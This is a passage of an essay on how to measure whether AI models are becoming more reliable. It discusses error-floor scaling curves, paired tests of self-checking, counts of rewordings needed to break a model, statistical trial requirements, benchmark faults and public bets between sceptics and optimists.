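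Even measures designed to capture reliability can be ambiguous. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks for AI agents, running each task five times. They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen a lot. This doesn't clearly support the sceptics, because the reliability scores were designed to be independent of accuracy. They score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that improved from never succeeding to succeeding four times in five would be far more useful, but its consistency score would drop from 1 to 0.36.

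### Does the error rate have a floor?

Researchers often describe a model's error rate as A·C^(−b) + c, where C is the computation used to train the model, A sets the scale of the errors, b sets how fast they fall as C grows, and c is the floor, the error rate that remains however large C becomes. Optimists expect c to be at or near zero, while sceptics expect it to be clearly higher.

Two such curves are hard to tell apart because they can nearly agree over a wide range of C before diverging. The table compares two made-up curves, 20·C^(−0.3) with no floor and 19.5·C^(−0.32) + 0.5 with a floor of 0.5%.

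| Training compute, as a multiple of the smallest model's | Error with no floor | Error with a 0.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.73% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.55% |

Suppose existing models go up to a multiple of 1,000. Over that range the two curves differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a 10% error rate by about one point, so nobody could tell from such data which curve was right. At a multiple of 1,000,000, the error rate on one curve is more than twice that on the other.

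Fits to real data have the same problem. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar curve to the arithmetic scores of Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For single attempts at GSM8K problems, the curve implied that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above roughly 14%. A formula that treated model size and training text separately put the limit at about 2%. GPT-4 scores above 90% on the same test, so a fitted limit applies at most to models built like the ones it was fitted to.

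Schaeffer and colleagues also found that their estimates stabilized only when the fit included models whose compute was within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's. The floor disappeared when they counted a problem as solved if any of about 100 attempts was right. A test of reliability therefore has to score single attempts or require every attempt to succeed.

An average error rate can also hide a floor below which errors do not fall. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models that answer questions about pictures, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted 40 curves, one for each combination of model series, benchmark and question type.

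| Fitted floor | Perception questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 72% of fits | 53% of fits |
| 20% or more | 20% of fits | 33% of fits |

So most of the floors were negligible and a minority were very high. But when they followed each question separately within each model series, accuracy in 31% of cases averaged below 20% across all the model and image sizes. In those cases, the probability of the right answer rose by only 0.014 from the quarter of settings with the least compute to the quarter with the most. These were open models of modest size, so the result doesn't show that larger or better-trained ones would fail on the same questions. Because an average can obscure such failures, researchers should publish results for individual questions alongside it.

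The test questions must have answers that their wording fully determines, so that the questions themselves don't create an error floor. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, no floor exists in principle for such questions, but every model has a permanent one where correctness depends on taste. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some errors will persist at any scale, partly on the basis of uncomputability proofs like those of Bastounis and colleagues. It also calls for measured lower bounds on how often such errors occur in realistic use. The proofs don't supply these bounds, since they are compatible with a floor of 1% or of one in a trillion.

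Forecasting new results would be a better test than fitting old ones. Researchers would fit both curves to existing models, publish what each predicts for the next few models, and then test those models. If the new models stalled near the floor, that would be evidence that the floor is real, especially if some of them used a new training method. No experiment can prove that c is exactly zero, but repeated tests could keep lowering the highest value that fits the data.

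### A better checker or an easier test?

A newer model can seem better at checking just because the test problems are easier for it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorted problems into four groups by difficulty and had models judge answers to them. On harder problems, the models rejected more correct answers, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. In the group of hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections happened because the model worked out its own answer and got it wrong.

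Suppose an old model and its successor each accept 95% of their right answers to problems they find easy and 60% of their right answers to problems they find hard. If easy problems account for 20% of the old model's right answers and 80% of the successor's, the overall share accepted rises from 67% to 88%. The successor looks like a much better checker, although it does no better than the old model when each checks answers to problems it finds equally hard.

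To avoid this, researchers could choose problems separately for each model, taking those it solves in 30–70% of attempts. Some problems will land in that range by luck, so the researchers would then collect fresh attempts. From these, they would pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same problem. The model rates each answer separately, and its score is the share of pairs in which it rates the right one higher, so guessing would score 50%. If the score rises from one generation of models to the next, the models are getting better at checking, not just at solving.

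Pairing answers to the same problem matters because, when a score compares confidence across different tasks, an agent could do well by recognising which tasks are hard, without finding any mistake in its work. Rabanser and colleagues used a similar score, but compared across tasks in this way. They found that recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely than earlier models' did. The models' ability to tell successes from failures improved on customer-service tasks, but not noticeably on a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

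The choice of score can also favour one side. Lu and colleagues found that models' verdicts were more often correct on the kinds of task they were better at solving, which an optimist could cite. A sceptic could cite the same experiment's finding that the gain from models checking their own answers had essentially no relation to how well they solved the task.

The paired test leaves out problems that a model always gets wrong, because the model has no right answer to put in the pair. Researchers would have to report separately how often the model accepts its answers to these problems. Such errors may matter most, since repeating the question doesn't expose them.

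### The cost of finding a failure

For the rewording claim, the most informative number is how many rewordings a search program must try before one turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a program succeeds on half of a set of questions within 50 tries for one generation of models, 500 for the next and 5,000 for the one after. Rewordings that cause errors would still exist, but they would be getting rarer or harder to find. If the figures were 50, 60 and 45, the sceptics would be right that higher average scores had not reduced the weakness.

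Programs of this kind already exist. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes one called MASTER, which rewrites a question over several rounds until the model answers it wrongly. To compare generations of models, researchers would need to run the same program with the same budget on each model, because a better program could make a sturdier model look weaker. They should also run the best program available at the time, since a determined attacker would use it. The experiments on attack and defence showed that the two can improve together.

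The older models must also remain available. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose their prompts, but Google had withdrawn it by the time they tested the final set. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

Statistical extrapolation might reduce the number of tries needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a few hundred prompts was to produce an unwanted response, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

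In Jones and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the worst of 10 rewordings causes an error 0.1% of the time and the worst of 100 does so 1% of the time, the formula predicts about 5% for the worst of 1,000 and 13% for the worst of 10,000. Jones and colleagues studied dangerous requests, so the method would need testing on wrong answers to reworded questions. It also could not settle Chollet's universal claim, because the formula assumes that the worst probability climbs towards 100% as prompts are added.

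### How many trials a claim needs

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect record. When p is small, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

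The trials have to be independent. If researchers made 30,000 attempts at the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam, about 55 at each, they would learn a lot about those prompts and much less about others. To support a claim about questions in general, they need about 30,000 different questions, drawn at random from the kind they want to describe. The rule also covers only ordinary changes, not rewordings found by a search program, because the program doesn't pick them at random.

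Comparing two models takes more trials than setting a limit on one model's error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, researchers need about 2,300 questions for each model. For error rates of 0.02% and 0.01%, they need about 235,000. At that scale, a program has to write the questions and calculate the answers. If one in 1,000 answers in the key were wrong, a perfect model would appear to fail 30 of 30,000 questions.

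### Faults that could decide the result

Faulty questions can keep any model's measured error rate above zero. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit of τ-bench that found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26, and the models' accuracy was significantly higher on these than on the full set.

Leaked questions have the opposite effect, since a model may have learned the answers. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private. A search for rewordings that make a model fail is harder to keep private because it sends every attempt to the model's developer, so researchers should write new questions for each generation of models.

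Choosing prompts because a model failed them, as Kelly and colleagues did, exaggerates later progress. If a model errs at random on 5% of attempts, a retest on the prompts it failed will show it passing about 95% of them, even if the model has not changed. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompts before testing any model.

When a change makes a question harder, a model's lower score can look like a failure of robustness, so tests should include human answers to every version, not only the original. Difficulty also affects comparisons between models. In *FormInv*, the more accurate models were much less affected by rewording on theorems where accuracy was 86–96%, but this relationship did not hold across easier and harder sets of theorems.

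Refusals should be counted separately from right and wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues counted refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as correct, Claude Fable 5.2's family pass^4 rose from 73.7% to 76.9%, but only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking of 18. In a test of self-checking, saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer is a success, but a safety filter blocking a harmless question is not evidence about the model's judgement.

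### Bets and predictions

The best-known wager in this area tested whether image generators could draw a scene correctly at least once in several tries, not how reliably they could do it. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in *My Bet* that better models would fix image generators' silly mistakes, and he staked $100 on it. According to Surge AI, the terms allowed ten tries at each of five scenes and required at least one perfect picture for three of them. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in five would pass about 99% of the time. Alexander later declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming to have won on the bet's specific terms, but disputed what the result showed about AI.

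A play-money forecast on the website Manifold is closer to this dispute. It is about whether Marcus will still be catching chatbots in glaring mistakes in 2028. It counts as yes if he, or someone in his role, finds three extremely obvious questions that a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. The questions must be ones that an average teenager could certainly answer, and "bizarre hacking-like tricks" don't count. The probability was 43% in October 2025 and, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, 40% in June 2026. But the terms don't limit how many questions Marcus may try, so a model that fails one obvious question in 100,000 could produce the same result as one that fails one in 100.

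The table sets out more informative predictions, with each side's view in a strong form that not all its members hold.

| Test | Sceptics predict | Optimists predict | If the optimists are right, sceptics concede | If the sceptics are right, optimists concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error floor on questions with definite answers | New models stall near a floor well above zero, even with new training methods | New models keep falling below earlier fitted floors | These errors are a matter of degree | More compute and training of the present kind will not remove these errors |
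| Self-checking on problems each model solves about half the time | Scores stay flat from one generation to the next | Scores rise | Models can learn to check as well as solve | Easier tests have passed for better checking |
| Tries needed to find a breaking rewording | The number stays about the same | The number grows with each generation | Breaking rewordings are becoming too rare to show that models only match patterns | Average scores have hidden a weakness that scale does not fix |

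The answers may differ between types of question, so each type should be measured separately. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the fitted floor was close to zero for most questions about reading text in a picture, but 78% for questions requiring reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes.
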